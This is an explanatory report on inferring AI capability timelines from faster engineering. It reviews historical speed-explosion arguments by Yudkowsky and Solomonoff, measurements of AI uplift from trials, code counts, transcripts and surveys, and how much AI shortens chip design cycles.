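# Inferring AI capability timelines from the speed of engineering iteration

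## The inference from faster engineering to earlier capabilities

Forecasters sometimes see that engineers are redesigning chips, running experiments or writing code faster than before, and conclude that some AI capability will arrive sooner than expected. For example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. A reader could divide by eight and conclude that a milestone once four years away is now six months away. Anthropic did not do this division, and it warned that the figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". But it did offer the figure as evidence that AI already speeds up AI development, and it added that AI able to build its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

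Inferring an earlier date for AI capabilities from faster engineering takes four steps. Faster engineering has to increase research output, and the extra output has to speed up capability progress. Someone then has to convert the rate of progress into a date and check that date against evidence.

### What each link assumes

Process speed is the rate of iterations, experiments or merged code, regardless of what the work achieves. An iteration is one full pass through designing, building, testing and revising a chip, a program or a model. A forecaster who infers research output from process speed has to assume that the extra code is worth as much as the old code and that the rest of the job keeps up. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding, every project needs the same mix of coding and other work, and the other work takes as long as before. Even if coding took no time, the researcher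 could finish at most twice as many projects.

A forecaster now needs an estimate of researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies what a researcher gets done per day. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the independent evaluator METR, calls this serial uplift. A serial uplift of three means AI is as useful as having every researcher work three times as fast at everything, while a parallel uplift of three would be like having three times as many researchers. From the eightfold rise in merged code, Kwa estimates a serial uplift at Anthropic of about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR think even that is too much to infer from one metric.

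Capability progress, the growth in what AI systems can do as measured by tests or real results, depends on computing power as well as researchers' output. Researchers who get more done still need machines to run experiments and train models, and Anthropic lists energy, chip fabrication and the supply of computing power among the things that could hold progress back. Forecasters often track effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. A laboratory that doubles its training compute and finds methods that reach the same performance with a third of the compute has six times the effective compute. Faster researchers can do a good deal to find such methods but much less to double the training compute.

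Even when inputs multiply steadily, the gains may look modest on the scale used to measure results. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy center, charts the ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onward. The ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithm quality grew exponentially. The programs did get much stronger, since a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%, but each doubling of the inputs added roughly the same number of points. A forecaster who expects capability to rise in proportion to research therefore has to specify which measure of capability they mean.

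Inferring a date from a rate of progress requires comparing that rate with an earlier one. Overall acceleration is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period, the baseline period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarized by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. AP (2026) reported the finding as twice the pace of a year earlier, which is a different baseline. Anthropic's baseline for its merged code is also inconsistent, given in the same article as 2021 to 2025, as 2021 to 2024 and as 2024 alone.

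Within about half a year, figures for Anthropic's acceleration included a factor of eight for merged code, roughly 2.5 for researchers' output and roughly two for capability progress from all causes. Only the last should be used to calculate when a milestone will arrive. If a milestone was three years off at the baseline pace, a twofold acceleration puts it 18 months off, and METR's range puts it 12 to 28 months off. This calculation assumes that the forecaster knows how far away the milestone was at the baseline pace and that the acceleration will stay constant. Mowshowitz writes that "a naive extrapolation", as he rightly calls it, could put full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops its successors without people, less than a year away.

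Testing a capability forecast before its date arrives requires a measure other than engineering speed, because the forecast was based on faster engineering, such as more merged code. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attempts such a test. It fits several straight and accelerating curves to the history of four capability metrics, then compares how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it remains unclear how much faster engineering contributed. Outsiders may also lack the data for a better test. METR notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

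### A series that sums to four years

The inference is easiest to examine in a version that removes everything that could slow progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, gave one in a November 1996 web essay called "Staring Into The Singularity". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) quotes the essay's premise that "computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work". A subjective year is a year as the researcher experiences it. For human researchers it is the same as a calendar year, so computers double in speed every two years.

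Now let the researchers be programs, as able as human researchers, that run on the very computers they design. Their first doubling takes two calendar years. After it they think twice as fast, so the next two years of work fit into one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, then six weeks. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

Call this total S. Halving every term gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which is the same series without its first term, 2. So S/2 = S − 2, and S = 4. After n doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed. By the tenth doubling, the researchers have done twenty years of work and run 1,024 times as fast as they did at the start. About a day and a half of the four years is left, and infinitely many more doublings happen in that time.

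The inference assumes that progress depends on research time rather than calendar time. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) pointed out that the history of computing fits both hypotheses equally well. Chip speed might double every fixed number of calendar years or every fixed number of years of research, and the record can't distinguish the two because human researchers have always worked at calendar speed. General knowledge of causes favors the research-time hypothesis, because chips improve when people work on them.

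The 2008 essay also replaces the steps with a smooth curve. If y is the subjective time that has passed and t is calendar time, then dy/dt is the researchers' current speed, and the premise makes that speed exponential in y:

dy/dt = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

As t approaches the constant C, y goes to infinity. If each doubling takes two subjective years and researchers benefit from gains immediately, this takes 2/ln 2 years, or about 2.9. It would take four years if the gains reached them only at the end of each doubling.

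Predicting a date also requires an estimate of when machines will match human researchers. A 1996 message titled *Nanotechnology* applied the argument with doublings every 18 months, which puts infinity three years after that point. It estimated the human brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second and the computers of the day at 10¹². Closing that gap, a factor of 100,000, takes about 16.6 doublings, or 25 years. Adding the last three years gives 2024, which the message rounded to "approximately 2025". A tenfold error in the estimate for the brain would have moved the date by five years.

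### Solomonoff's equations

Eleven years before Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had worked out a version with a budget in it. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let artificial researchers become more numerous, where Yudkowsky made them faster. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, counted so that the human community alone is 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

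dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The upper equation makes the community grow by whatever the money buys. In the lower one, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it. Solomonoff took the cost of computing to halve every four years when only humans do the work, which fixes A at (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. Once machines have doubled the community, the halving takes two years. Together the equations give

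dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because growth depends on the square of c, the community becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. If a year's spending at starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community (R = 1), Solomonoff's figure for the time this takes is 4.62 years. A tenth of the money gives 11.11 years and a hundredth gives 21.51, so cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the date by only about 17 years. Solving the equation exactly shortens each figure by about a tenth of a year.

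To estimate a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, and that ten thousand such machines would match the world's computer scientists. Those machines would have cost 100 billion dollars in 1985 and, at the rate hardware was then improving, 100 million forty years later. Spending ten million a year from that point makes R = 0.1, and the community reaches infinite size around 2036. Under the equation, the community takes more than five years to double, almost ten to grow tenfold, and about one more year to reach a hundred times its original size. It becomes infinite about six weeks later. Solomonoff wrote that "infinity is a bit high" and settled for a community at least a hundred times the original size, which barely changes the date because the last stage of growth is so fast.

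Solomonoff did not trust the equations as they approached infinity, because infinities in science usually mean that a model has stopped being valid. Solomonoff thought the most vulnerable assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. That fall had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. For technologies not yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

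The two models also disagree, without data on either side, about how much extra researchers add, which matters for any laboratory with thousands of AI agents. In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky denies that ten thousand researchers can do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, so extra researchers are worth less than extra speed. In Solomonoff's equations, doubling the number of researchers doubles the progress. In an afterthought to his 1985 paper, he argues that a machine with n times the capacity would be far more than n times as productive, because its parts could share everything they know.

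### What the four years leave out

The four-year sum holds only if every part of the work speeds up together. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that the factories, the customers and the robots that handle the chips must all run at the researchers' pace too. Suppose instead that each doubling takes 18 months of thought and six months of waiting for a factory, and that only the thought gets faster. The doublings then take 24 months, 15, 10.5, about 8, and so on down toward six months. Ten doublings take eight years instead of four, and the sum no longer converges. Growth is still exponential and fast, but it never becomes infinite. Software development also involves waiting. If a training run takes three months on the available chips, writing its code in an afternoon does not shorten the run.

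Yudkowsky tested how much the loop matters with a thought experiment about the chip maker Intel. If its engineers had computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they could learn nothing from the hardware itself, the next generation of chips might take 17 months instead of 18. If the engineers themselves ran on the chips, hardware six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times as fast. "Intel's engineers running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers," Yudkowsky wrote. He acknowledged that the Intel figures are guesses. Anthropic in 2026 falls somewhere between the two cases, since its AI agents run on the chips but the people who direct and review them do not.

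Each doubling also has to take the same amount of work. The economist Robin Hanson had raised this issue before the essay appeared, suggesting that getting smarter might become harder so fast that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky (1996) replied on the mailing list that no extra smartness was necessary and that "all you need is recursive Moore's Law" (Moore's law is the regular doubling of chip power). Hanson (1996) answered that computer power is not smartness and that the claim about subjective years needed an argument.

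The arithmetic supports Hanson's point that the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling takes 1.5 times the work of the one before, the series sums to eight years instead of four. If it takes twice the work, the extra speed and the extra difficulty cancel, and every doubling takes two years forever. Forecasters now discuss this as returns to research. In the same exchange, Kitchen (1996) gave a reason to suspect that the work does grow. Computers were already helping to design their successors, through simulators and layout software, and the number of designers had risen for decades. If the doubling time stayed at two years despite this help, then two years was not the pace of a fixed group of unaided people. Kitchen expected intelligent machines to produce a steady doubling time, perhaps a shorter one, and no singularity.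 This history seems to me hard to reconcile with the premise, since the two-year figure comes from the same period.

(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "The premise cannot easily absorb this history, because it borrows its two years from exactly that period.")

Finally, the inference holds only if a lack of speed is what limits capability. Chalmers distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. In a speed explosion, faster processors make faster designers, who make faster processors. In an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, a machine better than people at designing machines designs an even better one, and so on. Either could happen without the other, and Chalmers does not count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence. The two can also happen together. If each generation is twice as fast and 10%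 more intelligent than the last, ten generations make machines a thousand times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent within the same four years.

Yudkowsky's series describes a pure speed explosion. It predicts only computing speed, so a forecaster who wants to predict a new capability must also assume that fast researchers of human ability would find it. That assumption is reasonable for a problem that people could solve given a few centuries, but it fails where the problem needs a better mind. Yudkowsky's example in 2008 was that a chimpanzee cannot do in four years what a human does in one. Chalmers thought the main obstacle to AI was finding the right algorithms, so he distrusted forecasts based on hardware. Yudkowsky came to distrust them too, and he now describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as obsolete.

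Anthropic makes a more practical case that speed matters. It concedes that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which problems to work on, but argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. It says most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which faster iteration directly helps. The 1996 debate had no evidence on this point. Anthropic's argument can at least be tested, because researchers can trace past gains and see how many came from accumulated small fixes and how many from a few rare ideas.

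## Measuring how fast engineers and researchers work

Measuring how much AI speeds up an engineer means comparing the time a task took with AI to the time it would have taken without it. Nobody observes the second time, so every speedup figure includes an estimate of it. Random assignment gives the most direct estimate, because similar tasks go to people with and without AI. Counts of merged code compare today's output with output before AI. Other methods rely on the judgment of a language model that reads the work or of the people who did it.

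Trials tend to report the change in time taken, while most other sources report a multiple of speed. A 20% reduction in time is a 1.25x speedup, and a 50% reduction is a 2x speedup.

### Trials with random assignment

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR in the first half of 2025 with 16 developers of large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a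 code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off. The 34 economists predicted a 39% cut, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The trial's main strength is that developers defined their tasks before the coin flip. AI can make code longer or lead people to split one change into several, but neither makes a predefined task finish sooner. On tasks where they could use AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work. Those tasks took 19% longer, yet measuring lines per hour actually worked would have shown a gain of roughly a quarter.

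The sample was small, and by chance slightly harder tasks landed on the AI side. The raw averages differed by 34%, and the estimate of 19% corrects for this imbalance. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2% to 39% longer. Developers timed themselves, although the researchers checked a subset of the times against screen recordings. In the recordings, developers with AI spent less of their time coding and searching for information, and more prompting, waiting, reviewing AI output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

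Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with their code and the size of the projects contributed to the slowdown, and they warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. The result also applies only to the models of early 2025. The developers were wrong about whether AI had helped them, even though they had just done the work, and that finding may hold for longer than the slowdown.

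METR started a second trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models made recruitment harder, as more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50. Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

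The second trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, it estimates a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. The central estimates mean that developers worked about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast with AI, but both intervals include no effect.

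Withholding tasks from a trial can hide much of the speedup from AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, six take nine hours each and four take one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 58, a speedup of 1.7. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the researchers measure a speedup of only 1.1 on the other six.

METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. It believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. Developers who used coding agents also struggled to report how many hours a task had taken, because agents work on their own for long stretches and developers often did something else in the meantime.

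A trial can avoid the refusals by letting every participant use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speedup of 1.8. This is the gain from one model over another on a single task with a clear score. To estimate the speedup over unaided work, a forecaster would have to multiply 1.8 by the speedup from Opus 4.6 on the same task, which this comparison does not measure.

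### Counting merged code

Output counts are much easier to collect than trial results because software teams already record everything they merge. Kwa puts Anthropic's merged lines of code per contributor at 2.5 times the earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The count more than doubled between the first two of these quarters, then grew by 38% in the next. Extrapolating from the first increase would have predicted more than 13 times the earlier level for the second quarter of 2026.

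Both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio can be misleading. Anthropic counts anyone who has written code in the past twelve months as a contributor, so the average falls if salespeople start writing occasional scripts and rises if people who rarely code stop coding. Kwa thinks neither effect is likely to be large and worries more about the length of the code. Data from METR's 2025 trial suggest that developers with AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task as those without it. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83, which Kwa calls sketchy, reduces it to a rise of about 4.4 times.

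Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise, because AI was already writing most of the code when the count was 2.5. But he notes that people who work very fast with AI may stop reading the code, which could then become more bloated.

Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic lists these fixes among the work that would not otherwise have happened, so although they were useful, they did not save the company four years of an engineer's time.

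The choice of unit also matters. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, from January 2026, reports a 67% increase in merged pull requests per engineer per day. A pull request is a package of changes that a developer submits for merging. The 67% increase is a factor of 1.67, well below the factor of 2.5 for lines of code in the preceding quarter, although the two figures may not share a baseline.

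The most detailed study of pull requests, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), analyzed the records of 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

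The researchers estimated how much of the increase came from AI by comparing each developer's monthly output before and after that person started using it. They subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The subtraction removes the effect of pressure from the target and of anything else that affected everyone at once. It also removes any benefit from AI that reached the whole firm at the same time, such as automated code review, so 1.46 could be too low.

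Two other methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Even so, researchers with complete records from one firm could defend multipliers from about 1.15 to 2.1.

Developers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests to meet the public target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. By April 2026 developers were changing about 2.2 times as many lines as before but submitting only 1.8 times as many pull requests, by the study's less conservative estimate. This supports the suspicion that lines of code make the gain look larger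 than pull requests do.

The gains varied widely around the average. The heaviest quarter of AI users roughly tripled their output and the lightest users gained nothing, though this may be because productive people use AI more. In code repositories created since 2022, starting to use AI raised output by 44%. In older repositories the gain was 12% and could have been due to chance, which fits with the slowdown that the 2025 trial found on mature projects.

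The count of pull requests also leaves out changes in review and spending. The load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers reverted no more changes than before. Monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The firm set no limit on this spending, and He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. They also acknowledge that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

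In July 2026, Epoch AI tried to measure work by its difficulty instead of its length. Three language models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to write each of 7,524 merged pull requests from the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Epoch AI took the middle estimate for each and spread those hours over the days the contributor had worked on the change. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the 41 core contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, up from 2% a year earlier.

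The 2% is only about two days out of 101 working days. The following quarter is a better baseline, with about three such days out of 422. The second quarter of 2026 had 69 out of 844, a rise too large to be explained by chance in a small sample. The 24-hour threshold is less certain because the three models ranked the pull requests in almost the same order but disagreed on how long they would take. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

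Epoch AI calls the result an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently. The share of exceptional days is also not enough to calculate an average speedup. In the latest quarter, 75% of days contained less than 12 hours of estimated work.

### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Epoch AI's method follows a study by Amy Deng of METR, who used records of the work in progress instead of the finished code. Deng collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven METR staff members in January 2026. She estimated the time they spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message, counting each window once even if the person was running several agents. A language model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of the output by hand.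 Dividing the estimated time without AI by the time with it gave factors from about 1.5 to 13 for the seven people.

This approach handles parallel agents, which the trials did not. The person with the highest factor ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Part of that person's factor of 13 may therefore be a real gain that a trial with one task at a time would miss.

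Most of the known errors make the factor too high. When staff estimated the hours for 34 sessions, the model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of theirs, and most were longer. Half an hour spent reading an agent's output without typing counts as no time. One staff member went through eight pull requests and judged that three and a half of them, accounting for 47% of the estimated hours, were work they would not have done without AI.

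The transcripts also cover only the part of the day that people spend with Claude Code. Deng gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours working four times as fast with it and four hours in meetings. Without it, that eight-hour day would have taken 20 hours, so the overall speedup is a factor of 2.5. She treats each person's result as a soft upper bound on their real gain, which she believes is substantially lower.

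### Asking the people who do the work

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was three times as long. It also asked about the value of their work, for example how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median answers to three such questions ranged from 1.4 to 2.

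The answers can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week without getting much further with the project. METR considers value closer to what someone tracking AI research needs to know, which is how much more each employee contributes, but admits that value is harder for respondents to think about.

Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts could easily dominate the sample.

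Respondents also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025. The trial found a slowdown during the same period, though it studied different people doing different work. Participants' estimates of how much AI sped them up differed from the trial's measurements by about 40 percentage points. A forecaster cannot simply subtract that gap from newer survey results, because it comes from 16 people using much weaker tools.

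In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra work. Anthropic still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

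Critics had already objected to Anthropic's earlier surveys, some of which had fewer than 20 respondents. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the survey results in it were little evidence about the level of risk, citing the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. The March poll had more respondents, but a larger sample would not correct an error they all shared.

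Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes that an outside party interview employees, managers and leaders, and give most weight to employees who understand exactly how the meanings of uplift differ. METR's survey report likewise recommends asking managers, who see more than their own work.

By the autumn, self-reported speedups had reached about twelve times. Cotra (2026) attributes this figure, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, to informal reports from Anthropic staff about the company's internal models. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, uses it to mean serial uplift, in which researchers are faster at everything they do. She does not give the question's wording or say how many people answered, so it is unclear whether the staff meant the same thing by it.

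The March and autumn reports don't establish that uplift at Anthropic tripled between them, because they concern different models, and one came from a poll while the other was informal. If staff meant speed, and if value lagged behind speed as much as in METR's survey, twelve times the speed would mean about six to eight times the value. Nobody has shown that the same ratio holds at Anthropic. Internal records might not settle the matter either, since METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the autumn assessment had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw it.

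### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on whether a forecaster wants to compare two models, follow one company over time or estimate how much AI speeds up researchers. A method that tends to overestimate gains can provide good evidence that a gain is small, but only weak evidence that it is large.

| Measure | What it counts | Which way it errs | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial on people's own tasks | Time per task, with and without AI | Too low when people hold back the tasks where AI helps most | To test beliefs about speed, as long as people will still work without AI |
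| Randomized trial on one fixed task | Time to reach the same result with different models | Either way, because one task may suit AI better or worse than the rest of the job | To compare a new model with an older one |
| Merged lines of code per person | Volume of code | Too high, because AI code can be longer and less useful | To see when the pace changed within one company |
| Merged pull requests per person | Number of accepted changes | Raw counts are usually too high; adjusted counts can miss gains that reached everyone at once | When records cover the same people before and after they started using AI |
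| Model-estimated hours per merged change | Unaided time needed to write the same code | Too high, with an uncertain scale | To follow a trend in public code |
| Time saved in agent transcripts | Estimated unaided time divided by time spent with the agent | Too high, because it leaves out work without AI and includes low-value tasks | To set a ceiling on one person's uplift, especially with parallel agents |
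| Self-reported speed | How much longer people think their tasks would have taken | Probably too high, by an unknown amount | As an early signal where no records are available |
| Self-reported value | How much more useful work people think they deliver | Probably too high, but less so than self-reported speed | For a rough estimate of researcher uplift, with the same questions each time |

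## Chip design cycles and the growth of computing power

Yudkowsky's 1996 series assumed that chip speed doubles each time designers complete two years of work. But chips also have to be manufactured, so a forecaster who hears that a company now designs chips twice as fast needs to know how much of the time needed to produce a new chip is spent on design. The forecaster also needs to know how much each chip improves on the last, because a company can release chips more often while improving each one less.

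### From plan to working chip

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the making of a chip into thirteen stages. (EDA, or electronic design automation, is the software chip designers use.) Architects first decide what the chip is for, how much power and area it can use, and how to split it into blocks. Engineers then write code that describes what each block does on every tick of the clock. Usually 20% to 30% of this code is new, and the rest comes from earlier chips or from suppliers who license it.

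Engineers then verify the design by simulating it with millions of random inputs and proving some of its properties mathematically. Once no serious bugs remain, the team freezes the code and moves to physical layout, in which software turns the code into logic gates, places them on the chip and wires them together. Engineers call the handover of the finished layout to the factory "tape-out".

These stages overlap, and estimates of their total length differ. Tom's Hardware says designing a custom chip from scratch usually takes one and a half to two years. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years from concept to tape-out for a high-performance chip. Verification takes the largest share. Participants in Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people who work on chip projects, put it at roughly half of project time. Wong and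 colleagues say it can reach 70% of the effort.

After tape-out, the factory takes three to four months to make the wafers, silicon discs that each hold many chips. A packaging plant then joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI estimates happens about eight weeks before the chip ships. Engineers test the first chips and, if they find a serious fault, correct the design and send it back to the factory. This respin adds months and can require a new set of masks costing tens of millions of dollars. In 2026, only 5% of the chip designers that Siemens surveyed said their first silicon had been good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens does not claim to know why. If haste is part of the cause, companies lose some of the time they save before tape-out to respins.

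Supply also limits the growth of computing power, because a better chip design gets more computing out of each package but doesn't increase the number of packages. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Epoch AI puts packaging capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 a year later.

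New manufacturing processes also have their own development schedules. Intel gave customers an early design kit for its 18A process in September 2022 and launched its first 18A processors in January 2026, more than three years later. The chips also need data centers to house them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the construction time for a gigawatt-scale data center at about two years, though builders can start long before the chips exist.

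### Where AI saves time

Nearly all the work before tape-out happens on computers, so AI tools could shorten any of it. Layout attracted attention first. Google's AlphaChip places macros, the large blocks of a chip such as its memories, one at a time on a grid, and learns by trial and reward which placements work well. Google's paper *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reported that the system matched or beat human experts on modern AI chips and took under six hours, while the experts took weeks. The paper also reported that the system became faster and better as it trained on more chips.

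Other chip researchers disputed these results in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They rebuilt the unpublished parts of Google's method and compared it with commercial software and with simulated annealing, an older technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the good ones. They found no consistent advantage for AlphaChip. Its developers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had not first trained the method on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. Outsiders cannot rerun the comparison on Google's own chips because Google keeps those designs secret. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (April 2026) still criticized AlphaChip for learning too little from each attempt.

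The dispute matters little for a forecast of computing power. Even if Google is right and AlphaChip saves six weeks of expert work, an 18-month design becomes only about 8% shorter.

The software company Synopsys claims that its new agent reaches verified design code up to 50 times faster (Burke, 2026, *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*). But if verification takes half the time to tape-out, eliminating it entirely would only make the design phase twice as fast.

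The best evidence about a whole chip comes from Jalapeño, a processor for running language models that OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) reported that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with help from OpenAI's own AI models. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, instead count from the first hiring in mid-2024, which gives about 16 months to tape-out in November 2025. The usual time is one and a half to three years, so the chip could have been designed anywhere from 1.1 to 4 times as fast as usual.

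AI's share of that speedup is unknown, since nobody designed the same chip without it. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI helped engineers explore designs, shorten verification and shrink the arithmetic circuits. Shan and colleagues report that AI reduced the area of two kinds of block by 8% and 10%, which improves the chip but is little evidence of how much time AI saved. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom also saves time by reusing logic across the custom chips it makes for different customers.

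The chip took nine months to design. OpenAI plans to install the first units by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the output only toward the end of 2027, about two years after tape-out. If the design would otherwise have taken 18 months, the time from the start of design to large-scale output fell from about 42 months to 33, so doubling the speed of design made the whole process 1.27 times as fast. If the design would otherwise have taken two years, the whole process became 1.45 times as fast.

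AI can still help after tape-out, especially with software. OpenAI says its coding agent Codex helped engineers get three open-weight models running well on Jalapeño within two months, although the original production plan had not included them. The three to four months in the factory may not be completely fixed either. Negele, in *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, concludes that chip companies could probably get from tape-out to mass production faster if they spent more than currently makes economic sense.

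Harder designs may also absorb much of the time that AI saves. Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity grows by roughly 50% a year and designers' productivity by 20%. At these rates, the work per chip grows by 25% a year and doubles in just over three years. A tool that doubled every designer's productivity once would therefore offset about three years of growth. This growing workload is part of why Moore's law has required ever more researchers.

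### How often new chips appear

The time between two chip releases can be much shorter than the time it takes to make either chip. A company with three teams on staggered schedules, each needing three years per chip, can release one every year without any team becoming faster. The lessons from one chip may also arrive too late for the next. In August 2026, before it had deployed any of its first-generation chips, OpenAI said that its second generation was deep in development and its third was taking shape.

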